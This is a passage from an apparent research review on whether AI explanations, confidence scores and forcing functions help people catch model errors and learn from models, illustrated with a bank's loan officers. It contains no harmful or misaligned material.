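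One remedy is to show explanations only when the model is confident. By the draft's estimate, this would raise accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 if every case had an explanation. The estimate assumes that the AI would be confident in 45% of cases and right in 91% of those. But it seems to apply the results from confident cases to all cases, including the 55% where students would see no explanation. If explanations have the same effects in both groups, the policy would raise accuracy by only about 2.3 points.

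If the AI is right 73% of the time overall and 91% of the time when confident, it is still right about 58% of the time when unconfident. That is above the break-even point, so withholding explanations for unconfident advice gives up a net benefit. Withholding them would make sense only if the unconfident advice were much worse, or if explanations did more damage there than with confident advice.

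### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Showing people how confident a model is may help them decide when to follow it just as much as an explanation would. Bansal and colleagues tested this on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. They chose examples on which the models were about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

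Around 100 online participants worked in each condition. In the basic condition, they saw the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews was a set of words that LIME had identified as important. The researchers could not generate usable explanations for the law questions, so they wrote short arguments based on a test-preparation book. The table shows approximate average accuracy, and its figures for people come from Schemmer and colleagues' data.

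| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with answer and confidence | Person with answer, confidence and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% | 88% |
| Book reviews | 87.5% | 84% | 90.5% | 92% |
| Law school questions | 58% | 65% | 69.5% | 68.5% |

In every task, people working with the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone. But explanations did not improve accuracy significantly more than showing the model's confidence score did. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. When the model was wrong, explaining its answer reduced accuracy on the beer reviews and the law questions.

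The explanations improved accuracy on book reviews by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because people could easily recognise most of the model's errors on these reviews. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they could find out early that the model made obvious mistakes. Those working on book reviews were also the most likely to say they had ignored the model's help.

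The researchers tried to reduce the harm by also explaining the second most likely answer when the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve, perhaps because doubting the model's answer did not help them find a better one. Explanations written by a person worked no better than LIME's on the reviews.

On beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful when it came with the human-written explanations, compared with 57% when they saw only the confidence score, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

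For a bank, this makes a confidence score the natural first thing to test. The score is easy to display, but someone has to check that it matches how often the model is right. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their review models' scores before using them because the raw scores did not match the models' actual accuracy.

### A model that is wrong half the time

The break-even rule suggests that explanations should do little good, and perhaps some harm, when a model is right only half the time. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with such a model. In it, 200 people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. They answered first, then saw the model's answer and could change their own. About half also saw SHAP values. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that half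 of its answers in the experiment were wrong.

On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times. The model's advice therefore lowered their average score by about 0.4 correct answers out of 12.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can increase harmful switches. In their analysis, people who found the model more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people with those beliefs followed more of its wrong advice. With those two beliefs held constant, greater transparency was associated with fewer harmful switches.

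The experiment gives only weak support for the claim that the SHAP values caused harm. Seeing them had a correlation of 0.04 with helpful switches and 0.11 with harmful ones. With 200 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be distinguishable from chance, so this direct comparison is compatible with a small harm or none. The researchers randomised who saw the SHAP values but not how people rated the model, and people inclined to believe in the model may have both rated it highly and followed its advice.

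### Different users and different explanations

Results from medicine suggest that expertise affects how much people gain or lose from explanations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how people diagnosed skin conditions with explanations from a language model. Like the medical students, members of the public became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Experienced primary care doctors benefited in both cases. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its advice before forming their own opinion.

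Less experienced users may lose accuracy when explanations are misleading without gaining any when they are correct. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over no explanation. If the true gain from correct explanations were zero, explanations would be harmful on average unless every one of them was correct.

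*Fool Me Once?* (2024) shows that better explanations can make decisions worse. In that study, 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation or none. Explanations helped when their correctness matched that of the AI's advice. People did worse when the advice was right but the explanation contained many errors. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was medically correct, the explanation misled them into agreeing with the AI.

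### Factory workers and radiologists

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports two experiments with people who did visual inspection for a living. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 radiologists in the United States checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions.

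All participants saw a score from 0 to 100 that showed how likely the image was to be free of problems. About half also saw a heatmap of the areas the model had flagged as possible problems. The score was the same in both groups, so any difference in results had to come from the heatmap.

14% of the images contained a defect or lesion, so a person who approved everything would have been right 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items correctly identified and the share of good items correctly approved.

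| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points in the factory and 4.7 points among the radiologists, without slowing anyone down. These gains are far larger than one would expect from Haag's average. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they are less likely to have picked out a favourable result afterwards.

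The two experiments differ, however, in how heatmaps affected people's responses to wrong predictions. Factory workers with heatmaps followed more right predictions and overruled more wrong ones, so explanations would have helped them at any level of model accuracy. Radiologists with heatmaps also followed more right predictions but, like the medical students, overruled fewer wrong ones. Their accuracy rose by 9.7 points when the model was right and fell by 6.9 when it was wrong, so the heatmaps would break even at a model accuracy of 42%. Because the model was right on about 90% of the X-rays, the radiologists' ordinary accuracy rose by about 8 points.

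The radiologists' improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. They found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps, but the share of healthy X-rays they correctly cleared rose from about 68% to 77% with heatmaps, which spares patients unnecessary scans.

The figures for wrong predictions are based on very few images. The model's reported accuracy implies that it misjudged only five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays. With other images, the workers might have caught fewer of its errors, and the radiologists might have caught more.

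### Why the factory result is different

The factory workers could check the explanation without relying on the model, because the screen also showed a picture of a faultless circuit board. If the heatmap highlighted a connector, a worker could compare the pictures of the two boards and see whether the connector was missing. A radiologist can also look at the highlighted area, but a faint shadow may remain ambiguous. The medical students had only the case description and an argument for a diagnosis, so they could judge the argument only by its plausibility.

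The heatmap also showed workers where a suspected defect was, which the score did not. That is useful to someone with about ten seconds per image, even though, as Senoner and colleagues argue, the heatmap adds no information to the AI's prediction, which is identical without it. A plain box around the suspicious area might have worked just as well, even if it explained nothing about how the model reached its score. The experiment is therefore good evidence for showing people where to look, but weaker evidence for explaining models in general.

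Another reason is that workers without heatmaps made poor use of a very good model. The model alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, compared with 88.6% for workers who saw only its score. Nobody had told these workers how accurate the model was, and they overruled 6.5% of its correct predictions, compared with 1.4% for workers with heatmaps. Workers with heatmaps averaged 96.3%, only slightly better than the model alone, so most of their improvement could have come from following it. Some did more than follow it, since 73% of them beat the model. In Bansal and colleagues' tasks, people could not have gained nearly as much by deferring to the models, which were no more accurate than they were on the reviews.

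A useful further experiment would add a group of workers who see the score and a statement of the model's accuracy, but no heatmap. If they did as well as the workers with heatmaps, the benefit would have come from workers being more willing to follow the model. If they did worse, it would have come from the heatmap itself.

Expertise seems to explain less of the difference. The workers had almost 14 years of experience on average, but using such a heatmap only requires comparing two pictures. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with untrained people online, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points.

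Credit decisions are harder to check. The loan officer can find out whether the card balances on the screen are up to date, but not whether high balances justify 11 extra points of risk for this person. The bank will not know whether the applicant defaults until long after the decision.

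## When do explanations help people notice a model's mistakes?

Explanations help people notice a model's mistakes when checking the explanation takes less effort than solving the problem, and when people have a reason to make that effort. Otherwise, explanations can distract people or persuade them to accept a wrong answer.

### Answers that people can check

Fok and Weld (2022), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the user verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If an AI system outputs only that the maze has a way out, the user has to trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws its route, the user can check whether the route crosses a wall. They compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

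People who can check answers can benefit even from a system less accurate than they are. Suppose a person working alone finds the right exit in 80 of 100 mazes and an AI system finds it in 60. The person checks each route, accepts the 60 correct ones and solves the other 40 alone. If those 40 are no harder than average, the person gets about 32 of them right, for a total of 92.

A list of feature weights, like the one on the loan officer's screen, doesn't allow this kind of check. Fok and Weld expect familiar reasons to confirm what the officer already believes, and unfamiliar ones to be easy to explain away. At best, a reason is so clearly irrelevant that the officer can dismiss the score, as with the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow.

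On this view, an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision, because a person can use a drawn route to check the exit even if the system found it another way. Faithfulness still matters to a developer who wants to know whether the system will work on new mazes.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments and credit explanations with complementary performance in only five, including mazes and factual questions. In another three, including Bansal and colleagues' reviews and law school questions, people also achieved it without explanations. This pattern fits the theory, as does the success of the factory workers who could compare two circuit boards. But Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the results were known, so the list is not an independent test of the theory.

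### Whether checking is worth the effort

People may not check an answer even when they can. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefits. They can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes no effort but risks a mistake. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

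They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in pilot studies. When it was wrong, the route to its suggested exit passed through a wall.

| New participants | What the researchers varied or measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | Maze size, and whether the screen highlighted the AI's route | The route reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
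| 170 | Route written as directions ("left, up, right") instead of highlighted | Overreliance was higher with written directions |
| 31 | How obvious the AI's error was | Overreliance was zero when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 114 | Bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 for each correct answer | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| 76 | How much money people thought an explanation was worth | People valued explanations more in harder mazes and when they were easier to understand |

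In small mazes, finding the exit was about as easy as checking the route, so the explanation made no difference. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, solving was slow but checking was still fairly quick, and highlighted routes made people more accurate. Written directions contained the same information, but people had to trace them word by word on the maze, and they accepted as many wrong answers as people with no explanation.

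The same reasoning can explain the effect of the bonus. If the AI errs in one maze out of five, checking and correcting its answers earns at most 0.2 cents per maze with the small bonus and 10 cents with the large one. A bank that rewards officers for the number of applications they process gives them a similar reason not to check the model's answers.

This account may also explain some earlier failures. Reading an argument about a law school question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so many people do only one.

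The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, though, because every wrong answer came with a visible error. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, a medically correct explanation sometimes accompanied wrong advice and misled people. The blue route result, based on only 15 people, shows that people reject an answer they know to be wrong. That result would be hard to reproduce in practice, because a system that could detect that its route crossed a wall could look for another route instead.

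### Details that draw attention away

Even a perfectly accurate explanation of a model can make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model that used either two or eight features. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the model's coefficients.

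In one of the experiments, 1,250 people each judged 12 apartments. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted the model's prices best. But they followed its good predictions no more closely than others did, and people who saw coefficients were less likely to correct its large errors. The results were the same when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical US levels.

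The coefficients were the model itself, so an unfaithful explanation can't account for this result. The result also complicates Rudin's case for interpretable models, since reading a model is not enough to catch its errors. The model's arithmetic, which people could check using the coefficients, was correct. The mistake was applying it to an apartment unlike the others, and people had to look at the apartment to notice that.

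Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that too much information had probably kept people from noticing the odd apartments. Two changes to the experiment support this. When people made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw the coefficients corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. When an on-screen note marked an apartment as unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared. The participants were members of the public, and an experienced estate agent might have noticed the unusual number of bathrooms anyway.

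Eye-tracking data in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) show a similar pattern. People who saw explanations of the AI's advice looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They seem to have read the explanation instead of checking the plan. The explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted or how confident they were, so the shift in attention may have done little harm in this study.

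### Explanations people prefer not to see

People cannot learn of a fault from an explanation they choose not to open. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most money.

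*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to ask for the scores and to avoid the explanations. In a version of the study that drew attention to fairness, they skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay did not depend on the outcome.

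When Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, this gap almost vanished. That suggests people were avoiding a reason to give up money, rather than extra reading in general. The fault here was discrimination, so the result may not extend to inaccurate predictions, which an officer with a bonus for repayment has good reason to find.

Chan's other experiment shows that people can also undervalue an explanation that would help them. An AI had labelled a loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate.

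The amount participants would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6% after this news, which should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the label, participants now knew that the AI had misread the gap and could discount the warning. If something else had caused the label, the warning still stood. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan led participants through this reasoning.

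This matters for the bank because officers often know things that the data do not record, and they can use an explanation to check whether the model has already taken a fact into account. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, suggest that people decide whether to look at an explanation based on whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel and whether it will improve their understanding. Chan's participants seem to have misjudged how useful an explanation of the employment gap would be, and to have avoided explanations about discrimination because they expected them to be unpleasant.

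### Reasons that persuade

Written reasons can make people follow advice more often without improving their decisions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested this in a global health competition run by MIT Solve. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 proposals should advance. They worked alone, with only a recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and written reasons.

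Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding reasons to the recommendation made evaluators follow it more often but did not improve their decisions. The reasons may also have led them to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons on subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgement, but that reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, because evaluators can check a factual claim against the proposal, but have little way to check a subjective judgement except by how convincing it sounds. Reasons affected the 72 experts in much the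 same way as the 156 other evaluators.

Mouse movements provide weaker evidence. Evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective grounds for rejection overrode the AI more often, particularly when it gave reasons. Looking closely may have helped them find errors, or they may have looked closely because they already doubted the advice.

In the 2025 conference version of the paper, evaluators made better decisions with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the AI gave reasons. In a later version, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, decisions improved only when the AI gave no reasons. When it gave reasons, evaluators rejected substantially more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. These errors are serious in a first round because later judges can reject weak proposals that got through, but they never see the ones already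 rejected. However, the panel's opinion is also a judgement, and a proposal it liked might still have failed.

Explanations can have this effect without being pushy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o provided a prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. None of the explanation styles changed accuracy significantly.

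Only the neutral explanations clearly increased how often people followed the AI. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, although this result was exploratory. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down, and the exaggerated language may have put some of them off. So if a bank asks its language model for a plain, factual tone, people might still follow the model when it is wrong.

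### Making people think before they accept

One remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a feature of the screen or procedure that makes people think before they accept advice. It may make them wait for the advice or give their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues found that such measures reduced overreliance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the measures also made people follow correct advice less often. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a bank that chose a version by staff satisfaction could easily pick the wrong one.

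A forcing function, like an explanation, has a break-even accuracy, but it improves decisions overall only when the model's accuracy is below that point. Suppose a forced wait makes officers reject wrong advice 10 percentage points more often and right advice 4 points more often. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the bank gains 0.2 × 10 = 2 correct decisions per hundred and loses 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so it does worse. With a model that is right 60% of the time, it gains 4 and loses 2.4.

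Deciding first helped in the apartment experiment and in Xu and colleagues' study of skin conditions, but it does not always stop explanations from misleading people. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' study gave their own diagnosis before they saw any advice, and explanations still made them more likely to accept the AI's errors. Deciding first also takes time, because the officer has to work through every case in full, which removes much of the saving the bank probably wanted from the model.

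An easier option is to tell people where to be careful without telling them what to do, as the note about unusual apartments did. INSEAD Knowledge describes an experiment in which players of a game received either recommended moves or signals that a position needed attention. Recommended moves improved the immediate decision more than the signals did, but players who got the signals also played better in the moves that followed. One player who had received recommended moves admitted becoming lazy and trusting them "without calculating".

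Another approach is to show people evidence for and against each option without recommending one. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that this did not significantly improve decisions, and that people made little use of the evidence. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a similar approach improved decisions without taking longer. The results may differ because people engaged more with the evidence in the earlier experiment.

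### Matching the support to the task

Confidence scores help in some tasks but not others. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of support on law school logic questions and on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. They chose the items so that the AI was right on six out of ten. The table shows how often people agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they found the correct answer when it was wrong.

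| Task and support | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: answer and language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57% |
| Visual puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions: answer and language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
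| Logic questions: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the logic questions, explanations from ChatGPT-5 helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones. People who saw them were well above the AI's own 60% accuracy, a case of complementary performance. Probabilities brought no improvement. On the visual puzzles, people did best with probabilities and were worst at correcting errors with explanations, but those differences could be due to chance.

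A likely reason is that readers can check each step of a written argument against the text of a logic question, but have to match words about a visual pattern to shapes, as with the written directions in the mazes. This is speculative, and the expert's arguments are a difficulty for it because they were also in words but helped less. Cohen and colleagues took those arguments from Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment, where they hadn't improved accuracy either. The new explanations may have been clearer than the expert's.

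Each group had only 20 people, who saw four wrong answers each, so each group's correction rate is based on 80 decisions. On the visual puzzles, the probabilities also came from a different model than the explanations did. Even in the best group, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

Asking people whether they feel surer can't replace this kind of measurement. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw the answer and rose only after they saw the explanation.

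An AI's probabilities can also be used to decide whether the AI or a person handles a case. Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of using the AI's answer whenever its top two options were far enough apart in probability, and people's own answers otherwise. Accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people decided every case. Nobody worked under this rule, so the 69.5% is only a promising estimate.

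### Knowing one's own limits

An explanation may also help people judge their own ability. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which experts made predictions in their own field and could delegate any of them to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively.

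The improvement occurred mainly when the explanation showed that the AI reasoned differently from the expert, which reduced the expert's overconfidence. For example, a loan officer who had always treated a recent change of address as decisive might learn that the model gives it little weight, and become less sure about such cases. This benefit is different from catching the model's errors and can conflict with it, because nobody checks the model's answer once the officer has delegated a case.

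In these experiments, people received a global explanation before they began work, whereas most of the disappointing results concern local explanations shown with each prediction. Explaining the model once, in training, would also leave more room on the screen for the applicant's details. No experiment described here directly compares the two approaches, so a bank would have to compare them itself.

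### Do long laboratory sessions exaggerate overreliance?

Many of these experiments ask people to make many similar decisions for a small payment. Bored participants may accept the AI's answers just to finish, which would make overreliance look worse than it is in the workplace. Marusich and colleagues' participants made 26 predictions for $5, and those in the first apartment experiment received $2.50 however well they did. In the maze study, people relied less on wrong answers when accuracy paid more, which supports this objection. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that people rarely let software choose their reply to an important email from their boss.

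The objection explains only part of the evidence. The medical students and the participants in Cohen and colleagues' staged puzzles earned more for better answers, and the evaluators in the health challenge were judging real proposals. In the maze study, overreliance was highest in the largest mazes. People had half as many of these to solve, but the sessions took about as long. None of these experiments varied the number of tasks while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how much boredom contributes.

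Some jobs also resemble laboratory experiments. A loan officer, for example, may handle dozens of similar files a day and see little consequence from any one of them. The experiments may even overstate how careful people are. Cohen and colleagues' AI was wrong on four questions out of ten, which gave people good reason to stay alert. When a model errs only once in fifty cases, users can check many answers in a row without finding a mistake.

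### Conditions a designer can check

A bank can find out before launch whether its explanations are likely to help officers catch errors:

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Checking is quicker than deciding unaided | Time officers doing each on the same kind of application |
| Explanations look different when the model is wrong | Mix explanations of right and wrong scores and see whether officers can sort them |
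| Officers still look at the application | Record which parts of the file they open with and without explanations |
| Their pay does not discourage them from looking | Compare how often officers under different bonus schemes open explanations |
| They reject more bad advice without rejecting much more good advice | Count the two separately, and compare with officers who see only the score and its confidence |

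The last check needs cases in which the bank knows that the model is wrong, and past loans are a poor source of these. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If an accepted borrower with a predicted risk of 31% repays, the score may still be right, because most such borrowers should repay. A better source would be copies of old files with known faults planted in them, such as an out-of-date card balance or an income with an extra zero.

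The number of faults has to be fairly large. Suppose officers catch 40% of faults without explanations, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55% with them. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, it needs about 170 reviews of faulty files in each group. If one file in ten contains a fault, each group has to review about 1,700 files. The bank needs more reviews if a few officers do most of them, because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

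## Do people learn from a model's explanations and keep what they learn?

People learn relationships from a model's explanations and keep using them after the model is gone, but in one large experiment this made their decisions worse. They are most likely to accept explanations that fit what they already believe. People learned more in experiments where they had to work out the answer themselves.

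### Testing people without the model

In a full experiment on learning, people make decisions alone, then with the model, then alone again. Only the last stage can show learning, because people may do well in the middle one by copying the model. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) likewise defines an explanation's value for teaching as the average of φ(H⁺), where H⁺ is the person after the teaching and φ is their score on a task they do alone.

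The experiment also needs a comparison group, because people improve with practice. Suppose loan officers decide 70 of 100 applications correctly at first, 79 with the model's score and reasons, and 74 after the bank takes both away. If a comparison group that saw only the score improves from 70 to 73, the reasons account for just one of the first group's four additional correct decisions.

What a test can show also depends on whether it scores answers against the model's output or against what happens in the world, and on when people take it. Most experiments test people minutes after the last explanation, which is too soon to show whether they would remember it a month later.

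### An investment game with LIME

Bauer and colleagues ran two experiments with all three stages. In the first, 607 people recruited online played an investment game for money. In each round, a player had 10 units and could keep them or invest them with a borrower. The player ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing if not. The borrowers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study. The player saw ten facts about each borrower, such as how competitive, patient and agreeable they were.

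Players made 10 decisions alone, then 20 with a model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. During those 20, one group also saw LIME values for every trait. Players then decided on the first 10 borrowers again, without help and without being told that these borrowers were repeats. Nobody found out during the game whether a decision had been right.

In the LIME explanations, competitiveness counted strongly against repayment and patience counted in favour of it. Agreeableness, which players had weighted most heavily, had little effect on the model's predictions. While players could see these explanations, they adjusted the weight they gave to all three traits to match them.

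Only some of these changes lasted. In the final stage, players who had seen explanations gave competitiveness 149% more weight than at the start and patience 59% more. The weight they gave agreeableness returned to roughly its original level. Players had already believed that competitive people repay less and patient people repay more, so the lasting changes were the ones that confirmed their beliefs. Predictions without explanations caused no significant lasting change in the weights.

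| Correct decisions | Alone, before | With the model | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and LIME values | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Players who had seen explanations ended up less accurate than the other group and than they had been at the start. Their main mistake was to avoid the most competitive borrowers, who repaid about 77% of the time, almost as often as everyone else (80%). When the model predicted that one of these borrowers would repay, players with explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players who saw only the prediction.

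The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so players who also held it against a borrower were in effect counting it twice. A bank officer could make the same mistake by refusing a loan with a predicted risk of 18%, under the bank's limit of 20%, because the list of reasons includes high card balances.

The game probably exaggerated the harm from this mistake. Because nearly four in five borrowers repaid, a player who invested every time would have been right more often than either group or the model, which was right 69% of the time. Anything that made players more suspicious was therefore likely to cost them money. With more defaulters, the same change in weights might have done less harm. Even so, the experiment shows that knowledge transfer can succeed, in that people adopt the model's relations, and still leave them worse at the task.

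### Confirmation bias among property experts

The second experiment used SHAP. Its 153 participants, who worked in the German property industry and averaged almost 14 years in it, estimated asking prices per square metre for apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. The apartments differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green party voters in the district.

In the middle stage, the experts priced eight apartments with no help, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values. Before and after this stage, they used sliders to say how many euros each attribute added to or took off the price, so Bauer and colleagues could measure their beliefs directly instead of inferring them from decisions.

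Experts who saw SHAP values changed their beliefs by €299 on average, compared with €165 for those who saw only predictions. Experts with no help changed theirs by €166, so changes of about €165 seem to be ordinary variation in people's answers. By another estimate, the explanations moved beliefs about a quarter of the way towards the SHAP values. An expert who thought a balcony added €200, and then saw a SHAP value of €600, would end up believing it added about €300.

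How much an explanation shifted an expert's belief depended on whether it confirmed what the expert already believed. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both had the same sign, for example if the expert believed that a balcony raises the price and the balcony's SHAP value was positive. The table shows how much an expert's final belief rose for each extra euro in the SHAP value.

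| Expert's confidence in the earlier belief | Explanation contradicted it | Explanation confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | €0.34 | €0.45 |
| High | €0.15 | €0.45 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the difference in the second row is too large for that. Confident experts responded as much as anyone to explanations they agreed with, but largely discounted those they didn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports what one already believes.

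Bauer and colleagues argue that a rational person would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it matched their beliefs. This standard may be too strict. The experts never learned whether the model's predictions were right, and someone who knows a market well could reasonably take a strange explanation as a sign that the model is poor. Even if the experts were reasonable, this is a problem for knowledge transfer, because people are least likely to accept the relations they could learn the most from. Employment counsellors have also had to weigh their own beliefs against a conflicting model.

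Confirmation bias can also widen disagreements between colleagues. If one loan officer thinks a change of address is a bad sign and another thinks it means nothing, an explanation that counts it against an applicant will strengthen the first officer's view and may barely affect the second's. Bauer and colleagues warn that the decision on an application could then depend even more on who handles it. They suggest that managers openly discuss explanations that conflict with what staff believe and present the arguments for those explanations.

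### Lessons applied in the wrong place

At the end of the second experiment, each expert priced one apartment in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany. The model had no data from Chemnitz, and different attributes predict prices there. In the SHAP explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne, a high share of Green voters added about €650 per square metre to the predicted price, and a low share subtracted about €610.

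| Average price estimate in Chemnitz, per square metre | Few Green voters | Many Green voters |
|---|---|---|
| No help earlier | €4,752 | €5,231 |
| Predictions only | €5,141 | €4,600 |
| Predictions and SHAP values | €3,140 | €6,092 |

Compared with experts who had seen only predictions, those who had also seen SHAP values priced the apartment 39% lower in a district with few Green voters and 32% higher in a district with many. They seem to have applied what they learned about two rich western cities to a market where it didn't hold. Their average prices for the two districts differed by €2,952, more than twice the gap SHAP had shown in the western cities, even though the apartments were much cheaper.

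The exact sizes are uncertain, because each expert gave only one price and the second difference was significant only at the 10% level. Bauer and colleagues also found no significant difference between the groups in how far their estimates were from actual prices. The experiment is good evidence that lessons spread to other markets, but not that this made the experts less accurate there.

Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, treat such spillover as overgeneralisation and try to prevent it by explaining how two models differ. Their method takes the list of weights a person has learned for one task, w, and expresses the weights for a related task as Aw + b. A multiplies or recombines the old weights, and b adds to them. The method keeps the number of changes small so that people can remember them. For example, someone who has learned what predicts heart disease could be told that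 body mass index counts just as much in predicting diabetes, but chest pain counts less.

In the user studies, people understood the second model best with this kind of explanation. They also remembered its factors better than when they learned each model separately, although it took more mental effort. A bank could use similar explanations when officers move from personal loans to business loans. However, the method needs a model for the second task, which the experts in Chemnitz did not have.

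### Improvements that disappear with the help

Explanations can also have no measurable lasting effect. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) had 1,200 people identify three similar species of wild bee in photographs. Each person classified 10 images alone, 10 with a model's help and 10 alone again. Two of the six groups of 200 saw the model's prediction, with or without its confidence. The other four also saw an explanation, either similar photographs from the training data or visual features marked as relevant or irrelevant.

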